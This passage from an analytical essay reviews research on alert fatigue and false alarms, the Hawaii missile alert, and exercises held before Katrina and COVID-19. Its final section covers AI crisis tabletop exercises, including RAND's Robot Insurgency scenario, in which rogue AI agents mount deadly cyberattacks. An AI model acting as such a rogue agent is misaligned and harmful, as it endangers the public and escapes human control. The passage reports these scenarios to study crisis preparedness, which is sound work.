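The evidence did not support the cry-wolf explanation either, since the response declined about as much where recent alerts had usually preceded an attack as where they usually had not. It declined more where people had spent more time under alert in the previous three weeks, and Van Dijcke and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue was the main cause.

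That conclusion is plausible, but fatigue is hard to separate from experience. An alert counted as accurate if an attack followed in the area, whereas residents presumably cared more about whether a missile would hit their own building. By the summer, most had come through many alerts unhurt, including accurate ones. Some may have decided that their own risk was too small to justify another hour in a basement.

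Later alerts can also draw a weaker response because many of the people who were going to leave have already left. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS* reports that phone connectivity fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first evacuation messages in a disaster, while later messages had less effect, possibly for this reason.

To estimate how many people the alerts saved, Van Dijcke and colleagues measured how strongly movement after an alert was associated with lower casualties early in the war, then applied that relationship to the whole period. They estimate that if nobody had responded, there would have been 1,617 more civilian casualties, equal to 45% of the number recorded. A more cautious estimate, which assumes that people would have taken some shelter anyway, is 1,269, or 35%. As shares of the casualties that would have occurred without any response,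 these figures are roughly 31% and 26%.

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that a further 8% to 15% of recorded casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding in the later periods as they did at first. All these figures assume that the movement itself kept people safe, but places where people moved more may also have had better shelters. Even so, the alerts seem to have continued saving lives after people began to respond less.

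The response recovered around public holidays such as Victory Day and Independence Day, when the government announced nationwide that it had credible intelligence about Russian operations. On those days, phones moved about 50% more after a local alert than was typical at that stage of the war. People close to the front line also responded about twice as strongly as people 275 kilometres further away. Van Dijcke and colleagues infer that messages that restore the sense of risk can counteract fatigue.

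The holiday messages reminded people of the danger, but they also reported that an attack had become more likely, and people may have responded to that news rather than to a stronger feeling of risk. FREE Network's *Saving Lives During War* (2025) summarises a survey experiment that tested different evacuation messages on 2,006 Ukrainians. People rated a message as much more effective if it included a clear evacuation plan, while its emotional or persuasive framing made little difference. These were only opinions about messages, but they fit Witte's emphasis on giving people something effective to do.

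### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. This is close to the skilled official's false alarm rate in the earlier example. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing warnings while their skill has stayed the same, so they issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes.

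Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 onwards and found more deaths and injuries where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. This is indirect evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, since the researchers knew who was hurt but not who had ignored a warning.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, usually within a month, and asked what people had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have acted. The results imply that if the share of false warnings was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were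 about 39% lower. But the households came from only 17 counties, which may have differed in other ways, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

A larger study did not find the effect. *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Its four surveys covered 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Trainor and colleagues review earlier research on hurricanes and floods, most of which had not found people ignoring warnings because of past false alarms either.

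Laboratory experiments can vary the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer adviser recommended salting when the chance of frost was above a threshold that differed between groups.

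With the adviser's threshold at 20%, 29 of its 45 recommendations were false alarms. When LeClerc and Joslyn lowered the threshold to 10%, 38 of 56 were false alarms. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, students in the 10% group were less likely to follow the advice, trusted it less and made worse decisions. Raising the threshold to 40% did not help either, because the adviser then missed 11 of the 18 frosts.

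Students with the 40% adviser gave it the highest average trust ratings, but their decisions matched its advice no more often than the decisions of students who had never seen it. People's stated trust in a warning may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will follow it.

| Source | Alarm | Outcome measured | Did more false alarms reduce the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Dijcke and colleagues | Air raids | Phone movement | No, but more time under alert did |
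| Simmons and Sutter | Tornadoes | Deaths and injuries | Probably, judging by casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Tornadoes | Actions people reported | Yes |
| Lim and colleagues | Tornadoes | Actions people reported | No |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Simulated frost | Decisions in a game | Yes, at the highest rate |

### Noticing, cost and explanation

People often don't know how many false alarms they have had. Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), and 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the tornado warnings in most areas were false. Nobody announces afterwards that a warning was false, so someone who shelters in the bathroom during a thunderstorm may never learn whether a tornado touched down five miles away.

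In Trainor's study, how many false alarms people thought they had experienced did not predict what they did. In Lim's, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow the weather closely both notice false alarms and take shelter. If the actual false alarm rate does affect people who are unaware of it, the fable cannot explain how, since its villagers knew exactly how often the boy had lied. In LeClerc and Joslyn's game, where everyone could see the result of each recommendation, false alarms did affect people's decisions.

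The time and effort needed to respond may matter too. Sheltering from a tornado usually means spending a short time in an inner room. The typical Ukrainian air-raid alert lasted about an hour, and another could follow the same day. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, evacuating meant driving to a site in the hills. The dam's alarm had gone off falsely several times, and the mayor said in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that nobody joined him when he drove up there. None of these studies varied the time or effort needed to respond, so its importance is a guess.

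People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen, 35% described a warning without good grounds, with a few of these mentioning lies, and 7% described a test or a malfunction. If an agency explains why it issued a warning, people might be more likely to see the warning as reasonable even when nothing happens. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends openness to reduce scepticism.

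Giving the probability in advance has better experimental support. Students in LeClerc and Joslyn's study followed the advice more and made better decisions when they also saw the chance of frost. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate* found that the cry-wolf effect was stronger for firm recommendations than for probabilities, because the recommendations sounded falsely certain. Explaining how the risks led to a recommendation helped little unless people also saw the risks.

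### Lucky escapes

A false alarm gives people some reason to trust the next warning less, but a near miss does not. If a hurricane turns away at the last moment, the danger was real, and the next one may hit. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people often treat near misses as successes. Participants who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than those who did not.

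In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, published in 2012, they found the effect depended on how people interpreted the escape. Those who saw it as a disaster that *did not* happen underestimated the danger next time, while those who saw it as one that *almost* happened took more precautions. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling, though the choices were mostly hypothetical.

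This could explain part of the decline in Ukraine, where people could conclude from each alert they survived that they were safe. It also fits the pupil at Okawa who felt less worried in the playground because nothing had happened there two days earlier. Exercises carry a similar risk, since the players always go home unharmed. If Dillon and Tinsley's results apply to exercises, a debriefing should dwell on how close the team came to failing, even when the team succeeded.

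### The missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The warning, which began as a drill at the state's emergency management agency, told people to seek immediate shelter and said, "This is not a drill."

*Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018) presented the findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, to a Senate committee. The night supervisor started the drill during a shift change, after mentioning it to the day supervisor only minutes earlier. The day supervisor thought it was for the night shift and was not in the room. Staff then heard a recording that included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also the text of a real alert, with the sentence "This is not a drill." One officer thought the alert was real and sent it to the public,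 which did not require anyone else's approval.

KPBS's *Hawaii missile drill stated this is not a drill* (2018) reports that the FCC could not fully assess this account at first because the officer refused to be interviewed. The FCC's final report accepted that the officer had believed the threat was real. If so, he made an error of detection rather than pressing the wrong button by accident. The drill recording included the sentence "this is not a drill", which should have distinguished an attack from a drill, and so made the two harder to tell apart. Connecticut Public's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reports that the FCC advised agencies to stop using the phrase in drills.

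The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had rehearsed sending an alert, but its checklist did not cover withdrawing one. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, after sending a false alert the agency took 13 minutes to announce the error on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones.

A survey of residents suggests that the alert did not cause the widespread panic McGinnis described to the senators. Most did not seek shelter immediately, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, and instead checked the news, social media and what other people were doing. Mileti and Sorensen found this search for confirmation in nearly every disaster. One driver later recalled doubting the alert because she had not heard the sirens, which Hawaii tests every month. She was right, but she might also have doubted a real alert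 if the sirens had failed.

Some people were terrified, and others saw no point in doing anything. The Salt Lake Tribune's *What do you do in the face of an imminent missile strike* (2018) describes a family that first took the alert for another flash-flood warning and later sheltered in the bathtub. It also quotes a man who got ready for his round of golf because "There's not much you can do." *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019), the study behind the University of Georgia's report, includes other accounts of fatalism.

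Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, analysed 14,530 tweets from that morning. Before the correction, people mostly shared the alert, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. Afterwards, many complained that they had not known how to shelter from a missile, and some asked how they could trust the next alert.

The loss of trust seems to have been fairly specific to missile warnings. Residents told DeYoung's team that they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a missile warning. Some also became better prepared. Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues (2019) surveyed 209 residents of Oahu, Hawaii's most populous island, for *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert*. Those who had been more anxious during the alert were more likely to make and practise an emergency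 plan afterwards. But the participants were not a random sample, and they described their earlier preparations from memory. Hawaii has not had a real missile attack since, so nobody knows whether people would respond more slowly to one.

### A hijacking during an exercise

People may also wonder whether a real alarm is an exercise. At 8:37 on the morning of September 11, 2001, an air traffic controller at the Boston centre telephoned the military's north-eastern air defence sector to report a hijacked plane heading for New York and ask for fighter jets. The person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The controller said it was not an exercise or a test.

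NORAD, the command responsible for defending North American airspace, had scheduled a large exercise for September 11, 2001, based on an imaginary bomber attack from the former Soviet Union. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, examined whether the exercise had slowed the real response. NORAD's commander, General Ralph Eberhart, said that it took about 30 seconds to adjust. The Commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because more staff than usual were on duty.

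Eberhart had an obvious reason to play down any delay, but the controller settled the question within seconds. The short warning time was a much bigger problem, since the first plane hit the World Trade Center about nine minutes after the call.

Asking whether an alarm is an exercise can therefore take little effort, and in Hawaii it might have prevented the false alert, because the other staff knew they were in a drill. But asking only helps if the person asked knows the answer. The official with the report about the water plants could phone the contractor, who might not know whether someone was running an unannounced test. Organisations that run such tests need to keep a list of them and always have someone on call who can see it.

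### When a story becomes a false alarm

A fictional scenario counts as a false alarm only for people who took it as a forecast. A tornado warning covers a particular area and period, so anyone can check whether it came true. The film *28 Days Later* was not a prediction, so viewers had no reason to feel misled when the outbreak it depicted did not happen in Britain.

One reader may take a scenario as a story and another as a forecast, whatever its author intended. Those who take it as a forecast may also disagree about whether the author had good grounds for it, as people did about tornado warnings. A reader who gave the events a one in ten chance has little reason to feel deceived if they don't happen, unlike one who thought they were certain. The frost experiments suggest that stating a probability would protect an author's credibility. This matters most for dated scenarios, such as AI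 forecasts whose events don't happen by the stated date.

The Ukrainian results show that people can also tire of alarms that are not false, but this is weaker evidence about fiction. During those alerts, people were repeatedly expected to stop what they were doing for an hour, whereas film audiences only have to watch. Frequent drills that interrupt an official's work are more like the alerts.

Researchers could run a direct test by asking readers, before anyone knows the outcome, how likely they think a scenario is. If the events then don't happen, the researchers could check whether readers who expected them are slower to act on the next real warning than readers who treated the scenario as a story.

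## Government exercises held before Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19

Governments sometimes face a disaster they have rehearsed, while most readers of disaster fiction never face the one they read about. In July 2004, American officials spent about a week working through a scenario in which a hurricane flooded New Orleans, and Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. British, American and South Korean officials practised for epidemics in the four years before COVID-19. These exercises produced draft plans and lists of problems to fix, so investigators could later check whether anyone had acted on them.

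### Hurricane Pam

In September 1998, Hurricane Georges was heading for Louisiana but turned away at the last moment. Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, so the levees that protect the city would also trap floodwater inside it. State planners saw Georges as a near miss, and in August 2000 they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, describes the delays that followed. FEMA approved money for a New Orleans exercise in March 2004, and the planners had to spend it by the end of September.

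The planners had too little time to write a plan and then test it, as is usual, so they held the exercise first and used it to write the plan. More than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies discussed a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane called Pam. The scenario included flooding throughout the city, 67,000 deaths, and 200,000 to 300,000 people who needed evacuation after the storm. In the scenario, hospital generators failed before anyone could move the patients. By August 6, a contractor had turned the participants' notes into a 120-page draft plan covering search and rescue, shelter, medical care and debris removal.

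Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, so the predicted death toll was far too high. But the scenario was largely right about what would go wrong, including flooding, stranded residents and overwhelmed local agencies.

The plan was still unfinished when Katrina arrived. FEMA had thought the original proposal too expensive, so state officials cut six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm. They postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. Participants did not work on transport in detail until late July 2005, when they agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in place 50 hours before a hurricane made landfall. They also reported that transport planning was less than 10% done. New Orleans had reserved buses but had too few qualified drivers.

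The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on August 27, two days before Katrina came ashore. Under the agreed timetable, the buses should have been in place in the early hours of August 27, but no level of government had arranged them.

Officials did use other parts of the plan. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, recalled copies "flying everywhere" in the agency. Night-shift staff at the federal coordination centre went through the draft on August 28 and found tasks that federal agencies had not yet started. Rescue crews followed a method from the workshops, in which one team takes people to the nearest dry ground and another takes them on to a medical station. The crews saved thousands of people, and two of the three planned stations opened. But there was often no transport from the dry ground, and some people waited there for days without food or water.

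Eric Tolbert, FEMA's former head of response, believed that the response to Katrina would have gone even worse without the Hurricane Pam exercise. Tolbert had helped fund the exercise, and his claim cannot be tested directly. But the response worked best where the planners had gone into detail, and broke down at transport, which they had barely begun to plan. That suggests the planning helped, although finding hundreds of buses and drivers may simply have been harder than the other tasks.

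Officials recognised the warning. In briefing slides on August 27, FEMA predicted that Katrina would be worse than Pam. The exercise may have helped staff picture what the forecast meant, but the two days left were not enough to organise what they had put off for a year.

### Alice and Cygnus

In February 2016, the UK's Exercise Alice simulated a small outbreak of a coronavirus, the kind of virus that causes COVID-19. Exercise Cygnus, held that October, simulated an outbreak on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, but with a different kind of virus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) found that nobody in the health department or its public health agency had considered the two exercises together and asked how to stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

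Alice dealt with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people, and they discussed isolating people in hotels. The exercise produced 12 actions, including planning how to scale up testing, comparing quarantine with self-isolation, and writing a briefing paper on South Korea. The health department did not assign these actions to anyone, and it never produced the briefing paper or the plan for quarantine.

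Cygnus was much larger, with more than 950 participants over three days. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Participants therefore practised coping with full hospitals and large numbers of bodies, but not stopping the virus early. They also didn't have to judge whether the first reports were a real warning.

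The exercise report stated that the UK's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. In June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, 14 of the 22 were still incomplete.

The follow-up stalled at several points. In February 2017, a committee of ministers asked for work on stricter ways to slow a virus, such as keeping non-essential workers at home. Officials then set up a board to act on Cygnus but left these measures out of its work plan. The committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while the government was moving staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

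Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, told the Inquiry that this other work had left the government "match fit" for COVID-19, because it had recruited about 15,000 people who could move to new duties. The preparations also improved officials' knowledge of medical supply chains. But the board had already missed its original 2018 deadline, so Brexit was not the only reason for the delay.

The focus on influenza also affected preparations for other diseases. In the government's 2019 risk assessment, the worst case was 820,000 deaths for pandemic influenza but only 200 for a new infectious disease, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The estimate of 200 was based on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that spread to many countries in 2003 but barely reached the UK. The Inquiry found that officials had not properly considered whether the UK was ready for a pandemic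 other than influenza. England's new treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds in total, and testing and contact tracing were designed for small numbers of cases. The health department's board had recognised in September 2016 that tracking or quarantining thousands of people would cause significant problems, but the department paused its work on quarantine.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies office, told the Inquiry that it was unreasonable to plan for everything, and that her staff did not have time for many pandemic scenarios. Her point is fair for exercises, since nobody could have rehearsed the exact virus, but mass testing and contact tracing would have been useful against many diseases, so preparing them did not require predicting which one would come. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis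 Preparedness*, cite the UK's focus on influenza to argue that governments should plan capabilities for AI crises across many scenarios.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran an influenza exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In the scenario, tourists returning from China bring home a new strain that makes 110 million Americans ill and kills 586,000. Participants disagreed about which federal agency was in charge, states did not know how to request supplies, and the country could not make enough protective equipment. The New York Times published these findings from a draft report in March 2020, when the same problems were hampering the response to COVID-19.

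The draft report on Crimson Contagion was dated October 2019, about three months before the first American COVID-19 case. That gave officials enough time to settle who was in charge, but not to build mask factories. Crimson Contagion is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than Cygnus, whose lessons had been available for three years.

### South Korea's unknown pneumonia

The strongest case for exercises comes from South Korea. On December 17, 2019, about two dozen infectious disease experts discussed a scenario in which a family returns from China with an unidentified pneumonia and infects colleagues and medical staff. Two weeks later, China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, and South Korea confirmed its first case on January 20.

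Reuters reported in March 2020 that the experts had developed a procedure for identifying an unknown pathogen and ways to test for it, which the country's disease control agency then used for the real virus. Lee Sang-won, who helped lead the exercise, said it had saved a lot of time in developing a test and finding cases. Lee also called the resemblance to the real outbreak blind luck.

This exercise began much earlier in an outbreak than Cygnus did. The experts had to work out what the disease was, so they practised detection as well as response. Their choice of a coronavirus was at least partly deliberate, since Lee said they had been worried that a new one might arrive.

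But the exercise can explain only part of South Korea's success. The first case came 34 days later, which was long enough to use a new laboratory procedure but not to build laboratories or change the law. After its 2015 MERS outbreak, in which 186 people fell ill and 38 died, South Korea had changed the law to let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and had created a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing. Health officials asked companies to produce COVID-19 tests in late January 2020, and the regulator approved the first kit on February 4.

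The UK Covid-19 Inquiry links South Korea's fast start to these changes. It also says that Taiwan, drawing on its experience of SARS, expanded testing quickly and found people who might have been exposed within days. This suggests that a country could start fast without South Korea's December exercise. MERS therefore better explains how South Korea could test so many people, though the exercise probably saved some time at the beginning. The evidence that it saved time comes mainly from someone who ran it. MERS probably also explains why the experts were worried about coronaviruses.

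Governments can draw the wrong lesson from a real outbreak. The 2009 influenza pandemic was mild in the UK, and the Inquiry found that it gave UK governments a false sense of security. During Cygnus, participants relied on their memories of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. South Korea's outbreak, by contrast, had exposed serious failures, which the government then paid to fix.

### What reviews of exercises measure

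These cases are unusual because a similar disaster followed soon after each exercise. Skryabina and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017). Most of the studies measured immediate benefits, such as whether participants felt more confident or thought they knew more. Very few showed that an exercise had improved the response to a real emergency.

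Skryabina and another team later studied health staff who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Those who had taken part in exercises beforehand felt better prepared than those who had not. The study concerned a real event, but it still relied on staff judging their own preparedness, and staff who join exercises may differ in other ways from those who don't.

Confidence is a particularly poor measure of a government exercise, because participants who discover that their country cannot cope should leave less confident. Cygnus might therefore have been rated a failure on a confidence questionnaire, even though its participants correctly found that the UK was unprepared. An easy exercise in which everything worked would score better.

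Reviewers can also miss what the exercises left out, because participants cannot report learning about a problem that nobody raised. For the Inquiry, the health inequality experts Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot examined material from 12 British exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

### Missed, unfixed and unused

The exercises held before Katrina and COVID-19 failed in three ways. Sometimes the organisers left out the feature that later mattered most, sometimes participants found a problem that nobody fixed, and sometimes officials had a plan but did not carry it out. The table lists these failures separately because one exercise can have more than one.

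| Exercise | Missing from the exercise | Problem found but not fixed | Plans or procedures used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam, 2004 | Evacuation before the storm | Too few buses and drivers | Rescue and medical plans, in part |
| Alice, 2016 | Spread on a pandemic scale | No plan for quarantine | Unclear |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Stopping the virus early | Too little capacity in social care | Unclear |
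| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | A disease other than influenza | Unclear leadership, too little equipment | Unclear |
| South Korea, 2019 | Unclear | Unclear | Procedure for identifying a new virus |

When an exercise misses the key feature of a real disaster, officials can mistake skill at one problem for general readiness. In 2019, an international index reassured the British government by ranking the UK among the best-prepared countries. The Inquiry pointed out that the UK was prepared only to carry out its 2011 influenza strategy, which aimed more to manage illness and death than to prevent them. The organisers of Hurricane Pam left pre-storm evacuation out of the exercise partly because the state believed its existing plans covered it, although FEMA had already published an estimate that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own.

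Exercises create a different kind of overconfidence when participants find problems that nobody fixes. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found it "reassuring" to hear about Cygnus and its follow-up board because he thought people were dealing with the problems. But Hammond had warned a colleague in August 2017 that the programme lacked resources. A list of unfinished tasks would have given a minister less reason to feel reassured. The House of Representatives' Select Committee on Katrina similarly called the disaster primarily "a failure of initiative", in contrast to the failure of imagination that the 9/11 Commission had described.

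Officials can also mistake having a plan for being able to carry it out. In New Orleans, planners wrote down that rescued people would need transport from the dry ground, but they did not secure any drivers. In Britain, by contrast, ministers abandoned the 2011 strategy during the pandemic because they thought it inadequate. They may well have been right, but they then had to improvise a lockdown without guidelines for when to begin one. Officials had never properly tested the strategy, and its existence had probably made preparing an alternative seem less urgent.

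A plan cited in official documents may not exist. British risk assessments repeatedly stated between 2008 and 2019 that the health department had a national plan for SARS. When the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for it, the Inquiry received only internal plans from individual health agencies and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

Broader scenarios would help cover features that exercises leave out, but they would not have provided buses for New Orleans or carried out the lessons of Cygnus. Those tasks needed someone with money, authority and a deadline. A second exercise is also needed to show whether people can carry out the plan. Louisiana never held one for the Pam plan, so Katrina was the plan's first test.

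### Exercise Pegasus

The UK has since tried to correct several of these mistakes. In autumn 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise, with about 6,000 professionals in each phase. In an earlier tabletop exercise called Solaris, 17 groups of local emergency services and councils complained of inconsistent guidance and stretched resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*. The organisers planned to use this feedback to design Pegasus.

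The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report describes the disease in the exercise as a new enterovirus from a fictional island. The organisers kept most of the details secret so that participants would react roughly as they would in a real crisis. The three main days of the exercise covered the virus's emergence, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the damage. Participants could therefore practise stopping an outbreak, which had not been possible in Cygnus.

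In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2026), Baroness Finn pointed out that Pegasus took place on separate days with breaks in between, whereas a real pandemic exhausts people. The government replied that exercises also make sure people know each other and the procedures. Even if they do, an official who performs well on three days spread over several months may still struggle in the tenth week of a crisis.

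The government has published only some of the lessons from Pegasus, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) draws on early findings. Participants had tested a draft plan for respiratory diseases, and officials intended to adapt it for diseases that spread in four other ways, such as through food or insects. The department also promises access to a wider group of scientific advisers. In the Lords, Lord Scriven reported that local emergency groups had become clearer about their roles but lacked the money to retain staff who had trained in the exercise. Pegasus had apparently improved people's knowledge, but the groups could lose it when those people left.

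During the Pegasus exercise, officials tested the Biothreats Radar, a system that combines data on disease outbreaks from across government. They then used it in the 2026 hantavirus outbreak. This is a modest example of a tool carrying over from an exercise to a real event, but the government has not shown that the system led anyone to act sooner.

The full findings were due in winter 2026, about a year after the three main exercise days. The Inquiry had recommended publishing findings within three months of an exercise's end and an action plan within six. The wait is shorter if counted from the final phase, on recovery, which the government had planned for summer 2026. In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) warned that the government "appears complacent" about national risks in general.

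A progress table showed that work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus was unfinished. A similar table for Exercise Pegasus will be the most useful evidence on that exercise, if the government publishes it before the next pandemic.

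## AI crisis exercises for officials and companies

After Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19, investigators could check which lessons from earlier exercises officials had acted on. No AI catastrophe has yet allowed a similar check of AI exercises. There are now hundreds of these exercises, according to the web page for RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) So far, the evidence comes mostly from what players said during the exercises.

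### Two hours of Robot Insurgency

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise opens with 26 deaths in Los Angeles. It takes two hours and needs no preparation. Between 10 and 16 players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator chairs the meeting as national security adviser. Each player speaks for an assigned department but doesn't have to imitate its real head. An expert briefs the players and answers questions, and they then discuss what to recommend while notetakers record the main points.

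In the second turn, the players know that AI agents were behind the cyberattack, and they decide what to do next. The facilitator then asks them to look back at their first response. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

In all four runs, players argued about who was responsible, because the best response to one attacker ruled out the best response to another. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government that had mobilised against China a week earlier would have trouble getting its help.

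In the earlier example of the official and the water plants, each report was either real or harmless. The players in Robot Insurgency knew the harm was real, but it was still hard to identify who or what had caused it, and mistaking a rogue agent for a Chinese attack could start a war. Smith and colleagues report that players in every run therefore suggested investing in faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks.

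Players also wanted to shut down compromised machines without shutting down everything. They doubted that the government knew which machines were compromised or could switch them off. Without a list of vulnerable infrastructure, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They asked for backup systems, a way to tell an accident from an attack, and a back channel to China set up in advance. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications needed to coordinate any of this.

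Two groups considered what the government should tell the public, but agreed only that it would need a message. Some players thought civilians might have to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Smith and colleagues' breakdown of the participants adds up to 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth run consisted entirely of officials, but the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The findings pool all four runs, so readers cannot tell whether officials and analysts asked for different things.

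RAND's analysts drew those findings from the notes by listing the issues, capabilities and plans that came up. They did not test whether players got better at recognising a rogue AI agent, or ask them the same questions before and after the exercise.

### The same news, opposite advice

Another RAND scenario suggests that players often arrive with their conclusions already formed. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

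Players who cared most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or countering China's. Those who cared more about AI safety recommended steps that might give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Everyone had received the same warning, but their advice depended on the danger they already saw. Predd and colleagues' summary does not give players' views before and after the exercise, so it is unclear whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

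The choice of scenario can also shape what players conclude. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. The players' highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. That priority is sensible, but a scenario about a new virus was likely to lead them to it.

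### When a problem becomes a crisis

RAND's European branch took the same format to senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the ministers' own government has backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer can no longer solve the problem.

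Cyberattacks happen every day, so the officials had to decide when a large number of them became a national crisis. They had no agreed answer, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Afterwards they wanted governments to agree in advance on what would trigger a crisis response.

Such a trigger is a threshold in the sense of signal detection theory. Agreeing on it beforehand would save time and stop each minister from applying a different one, but it would not improve sensitivity, the ability to tell a crisis from ordinary problems. The officials would need better evidence for that, and in the exercise they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them about its own model. They also asked for independent experts who could evaluate AI models, and such experts would be more likely to improve sensitivity.

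It is mostly unclear whether governments have created the thresholds and plans that players asked for. The clearest follow-up has come from researchers. Mengesha and colleagues cite RAND's October 2025 outline of a plan for responding to a loss of control over AI, which two of the Robot Insurgency authors helped write. They also cite a 2026 proposal for criteria for escalating international AI incidents. A government would still have to adopt these proposals and assign someone to carry them out.

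Governments have legislated faster on reporting AI incidents than on responding to them. California's requirement that AI developers report serious incidents took effect in January 2026, and the EU's in August. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws rest on the assumption that someone in government can trace and contain whatever a company reports, but don't specify how. Britain's national risk register treats AI as a chronic problem, not as a possible sudden crisis, and no named body is responsible for working out what different departments would have to do in an AI crisis. An official receiving a company's report could therefore face much the same gap as the players did.

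### Forty-three games and three facilitators

Players in a RAND exercise discuss a story that the organisers wrote in advance, whereas players' decisions change the story in Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017. It typically has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. A game lasts four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), and Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, said that attempts to shorten it had not worked.

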